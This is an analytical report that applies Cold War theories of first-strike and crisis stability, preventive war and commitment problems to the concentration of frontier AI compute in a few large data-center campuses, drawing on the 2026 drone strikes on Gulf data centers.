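# Crisis Stability and Incentives to Strike First When AI Compute Is Concentrated and Vulnerable

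## Why a few large computing sites have become strategic targets

Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, means that a confrontation between states does not itself create pressure to attack. Cold War strategists developed the concept for bombers and missiles. They worried most about weapons that were powerful but easy to destroy, because such weapons gave both sides a reason to fire early. The same worry now applies to frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable systems of the day. Frontier AI runs on compute, which includes specialized chips and the buildings, power and cooling that keep them working. Much of that compute sits on campuses, single sites with one or more large data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts or more. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might want to disable a rival's campuses, and would have reason to fear for its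 own.

### Training a model and serving it

An AI model consists of an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, developers feed the model text and other data in large batches. For each batch, the chips calculate the gradient, the change in the weights that would make the model perform slightly better. Chips working on different parts of the batch then pool their gradients, update every copy of the weights and start on the next batch. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical run that uses 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million chips. That run would repeat the cycle about 1.8 million times over 100 days, or about once every five seconds.

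Training runs to date are far smaller. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster used to train Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, at about the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But the compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year.

Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for its users. Each request is largely independent of the others, so an operator can copy the weights to many data centers and send each request wherever there is room. Distance to the user adds relatively little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, according to Epoch AI, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives more weight to distance and treats it as a reason to place serving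 capacity near customers abroad.

The effect of an attack depends on whether the site serves models or trains them. When a serving site goes down, other sites can take over its traffic if they have spare capacity. A training run uses all its chips for one task, so losing a campus stops the run. The developer can resume from a saved copy of the weights only if it has another cluster of similar size. Neither attack erases a finished model whose weights exist elsewhere. The victim mainly loses time and computing capacity for its next model.

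However, the two are becoming harder to distinguish. Operators can split a campus among many jobs, and in much of today's training, models generate their own practice material, which is easier to divide among sites than the older method.

### Why compute gathers in few places

Training works best when the chips are close together, because they exchange data constantly. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* explains that warehouses within about 20 miles of one another can work as a single cluster, but that greater distances cause problems, especially for training. Inside the buildings, engineers pack the chips as tightly as they can. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Racks this dense need liquid cooling because air can't remove enough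 heat.

Such a cluster can only be built where there is enough electricity. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but roughly half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Few countries can host the industry at scale, and within those countries developers look for sites where they can get power soon. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. A developer that finds a site with abundant gas and quick permits therefore has a strong incentive to keep building there. Compared with several smaller sites, one large site also needs fewer sets of approvals and has fewer long-distance links that can fail during a training run.

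Concentration is mostly a commercial choice, which companies made with construction schedules in mind, rather than a technical necessity. In a hypothetical training run described by Epoch AI, chips at 23 sites are connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network adds less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centers and at most five days to a 100-day run. Nvidia has already tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can find enough power for them, and to spread their largest clusters over several sites once they cannot.

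### How much sits where

The ranking of the largest sites changes within weeks. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a Memphis campus owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, first at about 946 megawatts. By early November, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 leads again in Epoch AI's newer figures, at 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

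| Campus | Owner | Listed users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

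These are estimates of capacity, and about one in five will be off by a factor of more than 1.4. IT power covers only the computing equipment and excludes cooling and other overheads.

All five campuses are in the United States, and together they hold about 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites cover 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If power is a fair guide to compute, the five campuses hold about 13% of the world total, and plausibly anywhere from 8% to 22%. That is a large share for five sites, though far from a monopoly. No comparable figure is available for individual companies, because the contracts that divide up each site's capacity are often secret. But the list of users suggests that some leading developers rely heavily on a few sites, and that one campus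 can serve several of them.

Sites are also growing. By Epoch AI's count, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Chinese sites in the same data are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100 equivalents, roughly one-eighteenth of the compute at Colossus 2. The data cover sites outside the United States less thoroughly, so this comparison may miss a good deal. On present evidence, though, an American developer that lost one campus would lose far more compute than Huawei would if it lost Horinger.

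### Sources of physical exposure

A large computing campus cannot move and is very hard to hide. Stargate Abilene covers 875 acres, and its cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that data centers also depend on local power, water and data links. An attacker may therefore be able to shut down a site without destroying its computers. Damage to one site affects every organization that relies on it, which makes it a more attractive target.

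AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) observed that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep intruders out. They offer no defense against missiles. Brookings lists stronger measures, including underground construction and air defense, but calls them costly and doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

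Destroyed computing sites are expensive to replace, and the time needed is uncertain. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a campus the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for servers and networking. A country that cannot make advanced chips would have to buy them again from foreign suppliers, who may refuse. Construction at Abilene was to take around two years, while xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A successful strike could cause a delay anywhere in that range, or a longer one if chips were short.

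### The strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, military action disrupted a major American technology company's data centers for the first time, in a conflict that was not about AI. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states. On March 1, drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another strike landed close to an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires.

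Each AWS region contains at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another. If one zone fails, the others can carry its load. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard recovery plans failed because the two UAE zones were lost at once. Banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery all suffered. Users outside the region noticed little, so AP could describe the disruption as localized and limited. Services spread across continents were largely protected from an enemy with several drones, while those spread only across a metropolitan area were not.

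AWS initially expected recovery to take at least a day, but at the end of April it said several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still listed as disrupted. A second zone in Bahrain had also failed that month, taking the whole region offline. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three UAE zones. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second failure. AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that existed only in Bahrain.

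Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Vogt and Kollars see several other purposes, including punishing American companies and the Gulf organizations that use them, and warning of more attacks. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. The list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

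Iran then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. This was the only threat aimed at a frontier AI campus, and it is unclear why Iran did not carry it out. Iran may have been bluffing or deterred, and a ceasefire was in force by the end of April. An attack that spring would have destroyed only a construction site, because Epoch AI's data show no working compute there before December 2026, when the first 250,000 H100 equivalents were due. About two million are planned for 2028.

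The Gulf strikes show that drones can put large commercial data centers out of action and that some of the damage can last more than half a year. They are weaker evidence about the intentions of states. The facilities were ordinary cloud data centers, and their known link to frontier AI is slight. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Iran said it aimed to hurt the side it was fighting and did not suggest that it wanted to stop a rival from training a more powerful model. Iran was also already at war, so hitting a data center added little to the dangers it faced, whereas a state at peace that bombed a campus in Indiana or Inner Mongolia would be starting a war with a nuclear power. Vogt and Kollars similarly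 say that being located inside the United States or China gives a site some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

The UAE is revising the plans for a major AI data-center project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities, Reuters reported in September. Such protection could leave an enemy with little to gain from attacking. Between great powers, it could also tempt a rival to strike before the work is finished, or convince the rival that its opponent is preparing to race ahead in AI. Does the exposure of a few campuses make an attack on them more likely, and would protecting them help?

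## First-strike stability in Cold War thought

Strategists in the 1950s faced similar questions about bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, thought most Western commentators were too confident that nuclear weapons made a general war very unlikely. They reasoned that starting one would be suicidal because the United States and the Soviet Union could each drop nuclear weapons on the other. Wohlstetter and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a country's vulnerable weapons can give both sides a reason to attack.

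### Weapons that survive an attack

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one, an ability strategists came to call second-strike capability. The number of weapons a country owns in peacetime is a poor guide to this ability. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would make aggression a folly even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that, in an attack by that many missiles, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even in a separate, extremely strong shelter.

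He had encountered the problem in a RAND study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, on which he briefed the Air Force in 1953. Most American bombers could not reach Soviet targets and return without using foreign bases, but Soviet forces could hit those bases far more easily than bases in the United States. In 1958 he estimated that they could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power at the shorter range. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many of its bombers home and use the foreign bases chiefly for refueling. This made the bombers much less vulnerable while keeping many of the advantages of operating overseas.

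Surviving the attack is one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter lists for a retaliating force. The force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past the enemy's fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. It must clear all six to retaliate successfully. If 80% of the bombers that reached each of the five wartime hurdles cleared it, about a third of the force would complete the mission.

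Measures that help with one hurdle often make another harder to clear. Polaris, a missile then being developed for submarines, would be hard for an enemy to find. But an enemy might jam the long-distance radio signals that carried its orders, and its small payload would do less damage to sheltered targets.

Wohlstetter considered some dispersal of forces over more sites essential, partly because an attacker would then need a larger raid, which radar would be more likely to detect. But an extra base cost the defender much more than an extra missile cost the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft might cost $500 million over five years, while the missile that could destroy it might cost $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one or better.

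### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable weapons endanger both sides because they invite attack and because an owner who expects to lose them may fire them early. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could end up in a war for this reason alone. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a later edition (Schelling, 1980), the chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same way.

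In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so two clear-headed governments would hold back. Schelling then added a probability, P, that the enemy will attack even though it should not, through accident, misjudgment or irrationality.

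Let P be the probability that the enemy attacks. A side that waits gets 1 if the enemy also waits and −0.5 if the enemy attacks, so waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P. A side that attacks gets 0.5 if the enemy is waiting and 0 if both attack, so attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. At a P of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, while at 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1. If a successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, waiting is better only when P is below 1 − *h*, so a larger *h* means that a lower probability of enemy attack is enough to make striking first the better choice.

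Two governments can end up at war even if only one of them is unreliable. Suppose A believes B is 80% likely to attack by mistake. A will attack in self-defense. B would otherwise have waited, but it can predict this, so it attacks too.

But the calculation does not reproduce the spiral of suspicion in the burglar story. If both sides know the basic probabilities, those probabilities determine whether an attack is justified, and worrying about the other side's worries doesn't change the answer.

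Schelling's model produced a spiral of mutual fear once he added warning systems. Radar operators can mistake a bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment, any rule that reduces one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent good reason to act on weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to react, but such an agreement is hard to enforce because neither can observe the rules the other will follow in an emergency.

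A country may therefore gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. If a surprise attack by either side succeeds with probability Q, restraint requires P to be less than 1 − Q*h*. When *h* is 0.8 and surprise attacks always succeed, peace holds only while P is below 0.2. If better protection on both sides cuts Q to 0.25, peace holds until P reaches 0.8.

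### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

Schelling concluded, contrary to ordinary ideas of defense, that protecting a country's retaliatory weapons can stabilize the balance, while protecting its cities can destabilize it.

Schelling wrote that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". Shelters, submarines and air defenses around bomber bases increase the retaliation an enemy must expect if it strikes first. They also allow their owner to wait when a warning is ambiguous, because it no longer has to use its weapons quickly or lose them. Schelling suggested that Americans should perhaps hope for Soviet missile submarines that the US Navy could not find, since a Soviet government that trusted its submarines would have less reason to strike early.

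City defenses can increase the incentive to strike first. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few bombers that survived a successful first strike, so its owner would do better by attacking first. Shelters can have the same effect. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that the attacker would need about 60 if the city had good ones. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that nationwide missile defenses generally erode first-strike stability when they compete with the other side's offensive forces. Similar reasoning had helped produce the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

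The arrangement is uncomfortable because each country leaves its own population exposed. Schelling compared it to the old practice of exchanging hostages to guarantee a promise. The distinction between retaliatory and first-strike weapons is also less clear in practice than in theory, since most weapons can serve both purposes. An accurate missile in a strong silo can survive an attack and retaliate, but it can also destroy enemy missiles if its owner fires first. American fears of a "window of vulnerability" in the 1970s concerned Soviet missiles of this kind.

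A computing campus is hard to classify as either a retaliatory weapon or a city. It cannot fire back, so protecting it does not by itself preserve a country's power to retaliate. Unlike a city, though, it runs AI systems that might contribute to military power. How far the Cold War argument applies depends on what a state could do with the compute left after an attack.

### Three kinds of stability

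Strategists use "stability" for several conditions that do not always occur together. First-strike stability depends on the two sides' forces. It exists when neither side would gain enough by attacking first to prefer that to waiting. Crisis stability is broader, because false alarms and broken communications can undermine it even when the forces are secure. Arms-race stability exists when neither side sees a reason to build up its forces rapidly in response to the other's.

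Writers use the terms for stability differently. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, ties crisis instability to incentives to strike first in a crisis, a meaning close to first-strike instability. Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, counted imbalances in conventional forces among the factors affecting "strategic stability", which gives the term a much wider meaning than the incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

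A treaty that limits missile numbers can improve arms-race stability but weaken first-strike stability. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have a 50% chance of destroying their target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. With a limit of 200 on each side, either side could therefore become able to disarm the other by cheating slightly, while with a limit of 800 it would have to triple its force.

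Schelling admitted that this model was too simple to make a strong case for arms races. But later RAND analysts reached a similar result for the superpowers' actual forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) saw no undue instability in those forces and warned that merely reducing their numbers might create some. They recommended combining reductions with better basing. Canavan, in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, calculated that stability also improves when vulnerable missiles carry fewer warheads. A missile with ten warheads might destroy several enemy missiles if its owner fires first, but a single hit destroys all ten warheads if the owner waits.

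Dispersing weapons can improve first-strike stability while weakening crisis stability. Wohlstetter warned that spreading nuclear missiles widely would measurably increase the chance of an accidental war, and that very decentralized control raised the same problem. He also noted that a bomber can take off on an uncertain warning and turn back unless it receives further orders, whereas nobody could reliably recall a missile. A government could therefore protect its bombers in a crisis without committing itself to war.

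### Putting a number on the incentive to strike

In 1989 Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and his RAND colleague David Thaler proposed a way to compare force postures numerically. Their report, RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, defines its subject as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first. Their index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of being struck first, then multiplies the two ratios:

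index = (A's cost of striking first ÷ A's cost of being struck first) × (B's cost of striking first ÷ B's cost of being struck first)

If neither side gains by going first, both ratios and the index equal 1. The closer the index is to 0, the greater the advantage of going first. In such calculations, analysts count the damage a side suffers and may add a penalty for enemy targets it fails to destroy. The example below includes only damage suffered.

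Suppose A and B each have 100 bombers on 10 bases, and 10 missiles that each have a 0.9 probability of destroying their target. The attacker fires one missile at each of the victim's bases and sends its own 100 bombers against the victim's cities. On average, the missiles destroy nine bases and leave the victim 10 bombers to retaliate. If every bomber that takes off does one unit of damage, a side suffers 10 units when it strikes first and 100 when it is struck first. The ratio is 0.1 for each side, so the index is 0.01.

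If each bomber is instead in a separate shelter, ten missiles can destroy only nine bombers on average, and 91 survive. A side that strikes first then suffers a loss of 91 units, a side that is struck first still suffers a loss of 100, and the index rises to about 0.83.

| Posture | A's ratio | B's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides on 10 bases | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.01 |
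| A in shelters, B on bases | 10/100 = 0.10 | 91/100 = 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Both sides in shelters | 91/100 = 0.91 | 91/100 = 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Both in shelters, city defenses stop 50 bombers | 41/50 = 0.82 | 41/50 = 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Both in shelters, city defenses stop 80 bombers | 11/20 = 0.55 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.30 |

The ten-base posture could be more tempting to attack than it looks from the averages, because there is about a 35% chance that the missiles destroy all ten bases and the attacker faces no retaliation. With separate shelters, at least 90 bombers always survive.

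When only A builds shelters, B loses most of its reason to attack, but A can still destroy B's exposed bombers. The index therefore barely improves, and B still has good reason to be nervous. City defenses lower the index even when every bomber is sheltered, because they stop a larger share of a weakened retaliation than of a full attack. If defenses could stop all 100 bombers, neither side would have to fear them, but two countries building up to that level would first pass through the more dangerous levels of partial defense.

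These numbers depend heavily on how damage grows with the number of bombers. If 10 bombers could destroy 63% of everything a country values and 100 could destroy nearly all of it, the index for the ten-base posture would be 0.40 instead of 0.01. Because the index uses ratios, it also doesn't reflect the scale of a war, so costs of 1 and 10 give the same result as costs of 10 and 100. The formula also has no term for peace, which in Schelling's example is the best outcome for both sides. The index therefore measures the advantage of going first for a government that already expects a war, not the probability that a government will come to expect one.

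### Political stakes and exchange ratios

Critics object that leaders rarely reason from exchange ratios, the number of weapons each side would lose in an attack, and that what they are fighting over matters far more. The historian Francis Gavin makes a version of this criticism in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). He argues that Schelling and his colleagues often relied on a simplistic reading of history when they wrote about surprise attacks and arms races. He also doubts that American leaders always wanted stability, since it made some of their political aims harder to achieve.

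Gavin's main example is the Berlin crisis of 1961. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, and could not expect to do so with conventional forces. In a memo that President Kennedy read that July, Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim first to raise the risk for Soviet leaders and force them to bargain, and only second to destroy military targets. Schelling had earlier explained how to remove the dangers of surprise attack, but he was now proposing to exploit the danger of escalation. As Gavin observes, Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, later objected that after a few rounds of this someone would decide to use "the advantages for a first strike". Nitze was attacking Schelling's advice, but his objection assumes that exchange ratios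 would start to matter once nuclear weapons had been used.

Schelling doubted that governments calculate neatly, and wrote that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be present and which studies the staff have finished. At RAND, Davis (1989) studied the subject through models of how people make decisions, in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*.

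Wohlstetter had anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks". A Soviet government that faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere, revolts among its allies or an expected American attack might judge a surprise attack to be the smaller risk. On this view, the risk of waiting depends largely on the political stakes, and the risk of attacking depends largely on how vulnerable the other side's forces are. Officers do much of this calculation for leaders when they choose bases, write war plans and decide what evidence should count as an incoming attack. Even a president who has never heard of an exchange ratio may hear from his generals that the country will lose its missiles unless it launches them within minutes.

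There is good reason to think vulnerable forces add to the pressure in a crisis, but the index doesn't forecast war. The same forces would have produced the same index at the height of the Berlin crisis and in a quiet year, although the danger of war was very different. The index is more useful for comparing two postures under the same political conditions, such as ten bases and a hundred shelters.

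## Preemptive and preventive attack

Schelling's householder shoots because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot him. A government that strikes first for this reason launches a preemptive attack. It thinks war is coming whatever it does and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventive attack is meant to stop the other side from becoming more dangerous later. The attacker starts a war that might never have come, because it expects that waiting would leave it to do worse in a later war or give way without one.

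Measures that reduce one of these fears may do little for the other. Sheltered bombers and reliable radar reassure a government that fears an imminent attack. They do less to reassure one that expects no attack this year but thinks its rival will be able to dictate terms in five years, unless it is confident that its bombers will still deter the rival then.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a government bombs a rival's campus to stop a training run that will finish next week. The attack is preventive, even though the deadline makes it look preemptive, because the rival would still have to test the model, build it into weapons or cyber operations, and decide to use them. The attack would be preemptive if the government had reason to think that the rival would strike as soon as the model was ready, for example because the government's spies had obtained the rival's orders for a disarming cyberattack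 on the day training ends.

A strike this late might also achieve little. A copy of the weights saved in the final week of training may be almost as capable as the finished model. If the rival has a copy at another site, the strike would prevent only the last few days of training.

A campus under construction is easier to classify. It has few or no working chips, so it cannot contribute to an attack. Bombing it in peacetime would be preventive, and the harm it aimed to prevent would be remote, because the chips would still have to arrive, the models would have to work, and the rival would have to choose to use them aggressively. But the classification depends on the attacker's reason, and the state of the building is only evidence of that reason. Iran's threat against the unfinished Stargate site in the UAE is a different case, because Iran was already at war and could use the threat to put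 pressure on its enemies.

Some attacks on compute would be preemptive. Armed forces that rely on AI to choose targets or direct drones need working data centers to run the models, so a government that expected an attack within hours might hit the enemy's data centers along with its airfields and radars. But most writers on AI and war worry about attacks meant to stop a future system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) describes an attack on American data centers and chip factories to halt a project to build superintelligence. The paper calls this attack "preemptive" because it would have to come before the system exists, but under the definitions used here the attack is preventive.

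Preventive motives can also create preemptive ones. A government that expects a strike on its computing campuses has a reason to destroy the aircraft and missiles that would carry it out. A rival that foresees this has a reason to strike sooner. Worry about the balance of power several years away can thus turn into the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so both should usually prefer some settlement to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information and reasons to bluff. They may also fail when they agree on all the facts, because one of them cannot commit to keeping the settlement. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006)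 develops this second explanation and attributes such failures mainly to large, rapid shifts in power.

In an invented example of preventive attack, two states, A and B, share something worth 100 in each of two periods. B would win a war today with probability 0.8, but A is growing stronger, and by the second period B's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.1. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20.

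If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140, while A can expect 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Peace preserves the full 200, so both would do better with a settlement that gives B 75 and A 25 in each period. But once A is strong, it can expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from a war in the second period, so it will not leave B more than 30. B knows this. Even if A gives up everything in the first period, B can count on at most 100 + 30 = 130, which is less than the 140 it expects from fighting now. B therefore attacks, although both sides know all the numbers and would have preferred the settlement.

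A smaller shift would have made peace possible. If B's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.7, B could still have expected 50 from a war in the second period, so A would have had to leave B at least that much. A could then have kept the peace by giving up a little over 90 in the first period.

AI might produce a shift in power too large and fast to buy off in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that scholars since Thucydides have treated uneven growth in power as a cause of war. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems would speed up the development of their successors, and one state might gain a decisive lead before others could respond. If AI spreads through economies and armies over decades, a declining state has time to catch up or bargain.

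AI also makes it harder for two governments to agree on the facts. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are difficult to count, and that existing measures of them are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models, reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and go to war with both expecting to win. Better information would help prevent such disagreements, but it would not solve A and B's problem, because they already had complete information.

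### The strike condition

A government deciding whether to attack a campus has to weigh the danger it would remove against the cost of removing it. A simple inequality captures the choice. A preventive strike pays when

s × r × q × D > C

- *s* is the probability that the strike succeeds in disabling its target.
- *r* is the share of the danger that a successful strike removes.
- *q* is the probability that the rival's AI will seriously harm the attacker if nobody stops it.
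- *D* is the size of that harm.
- *C* is the cost of striking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of success (s = 0.8). The rival would keep its other campuses, its engineers and any models it had already trained, so suppose success removes only 30% of the danger (r = 0.3). Let D be 100 and C be 10. If the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance of harm (q = 0.1), the strike's expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.4, well below C. If the attacker puts the chance at 60%, the expected benefit is 14.4, which exceeds C. The campus is equally vulnerable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker's beliefs about AI. The strike becomes worthwhile when q exceeds about 0.42.

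Those beliefs can change quickly because q depends on several judgments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give a state lasting dominance, that the United States is on track to get such AI, and that it would use its dominance to threaten the adversary's survival. If an adversary gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, q would be about 0.13. At 85% each, q would be about 0.61. A few impressive models and some belligerent speeches might raise a government's estimate from the first figure to the second.

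The strike condition compares attacking now only with doing nothing, but a government could also spy, negotiate, speed up its own AI program or wait for better evidence. It also treats the five quantities as independent, although a failed strike might make the rival more hostile and so raise q. And nobody can measure D the way RAND's analysts could count bombers. The inequality still helps locate disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether a government would bomb a data center may agree about how easy the target is to hit and disagree only about q.

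*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on how AGI would affect the danger of war. Fearon, a contributor, thinks AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would make D smaller than many people fear. Karl Mueller replies in effect that this may not prevent an attack, because leaders act on what they expect from the technology. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to being able to disarm it might still strike.

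According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A government that is unsure about AI may have a middling q, and whether that is high enough to meet the strike condition depends on C.

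### Who would strike, and why

RAND has produced the most direct assessment of how likely such attacks are. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, working paper, May 2025) sets out a framework of variables and applies it to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

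The published framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, quotes in full. They fit the strike condition fairly well:

| RAND's variable | Part of the strike condition |
|---|---|
| Character of the expected shift in the balance of power | q and D |
| Effectiveness of different preventive strategies | s and r |
| Costs of those strategies | C |
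| Belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable | q, and the part of C that restraint would avoid |

The last variable affects both sides of the inequality. A leader who expects a stronger rival to attack or make extreme demands will set q high. The same leader may also discount the losses from war, expecting the country to suffer them sooner or later anyway. RAND found that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

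The working paper and the published version both judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms and conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the second claim, the published version replaces "preventive war" with "preventive attacks", which suits the subject better because a state could sabotage a data center without starting a war.

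The strike condition suggests some reasons why the monopoly claim could be right, even though a state about to lose the race appears to have more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. AGI might also improve the owner's weapons and intelligence, raising s, and weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, lowering C. On the other hand, the owner may have less at stake (a smaller D), because a second state with AGI would end its dominance but might leave it safe. And if AGI doesn't protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, C remains high. The claim seems plausible, but it depends on AGI giving its owner military advantages before the rival catches up.

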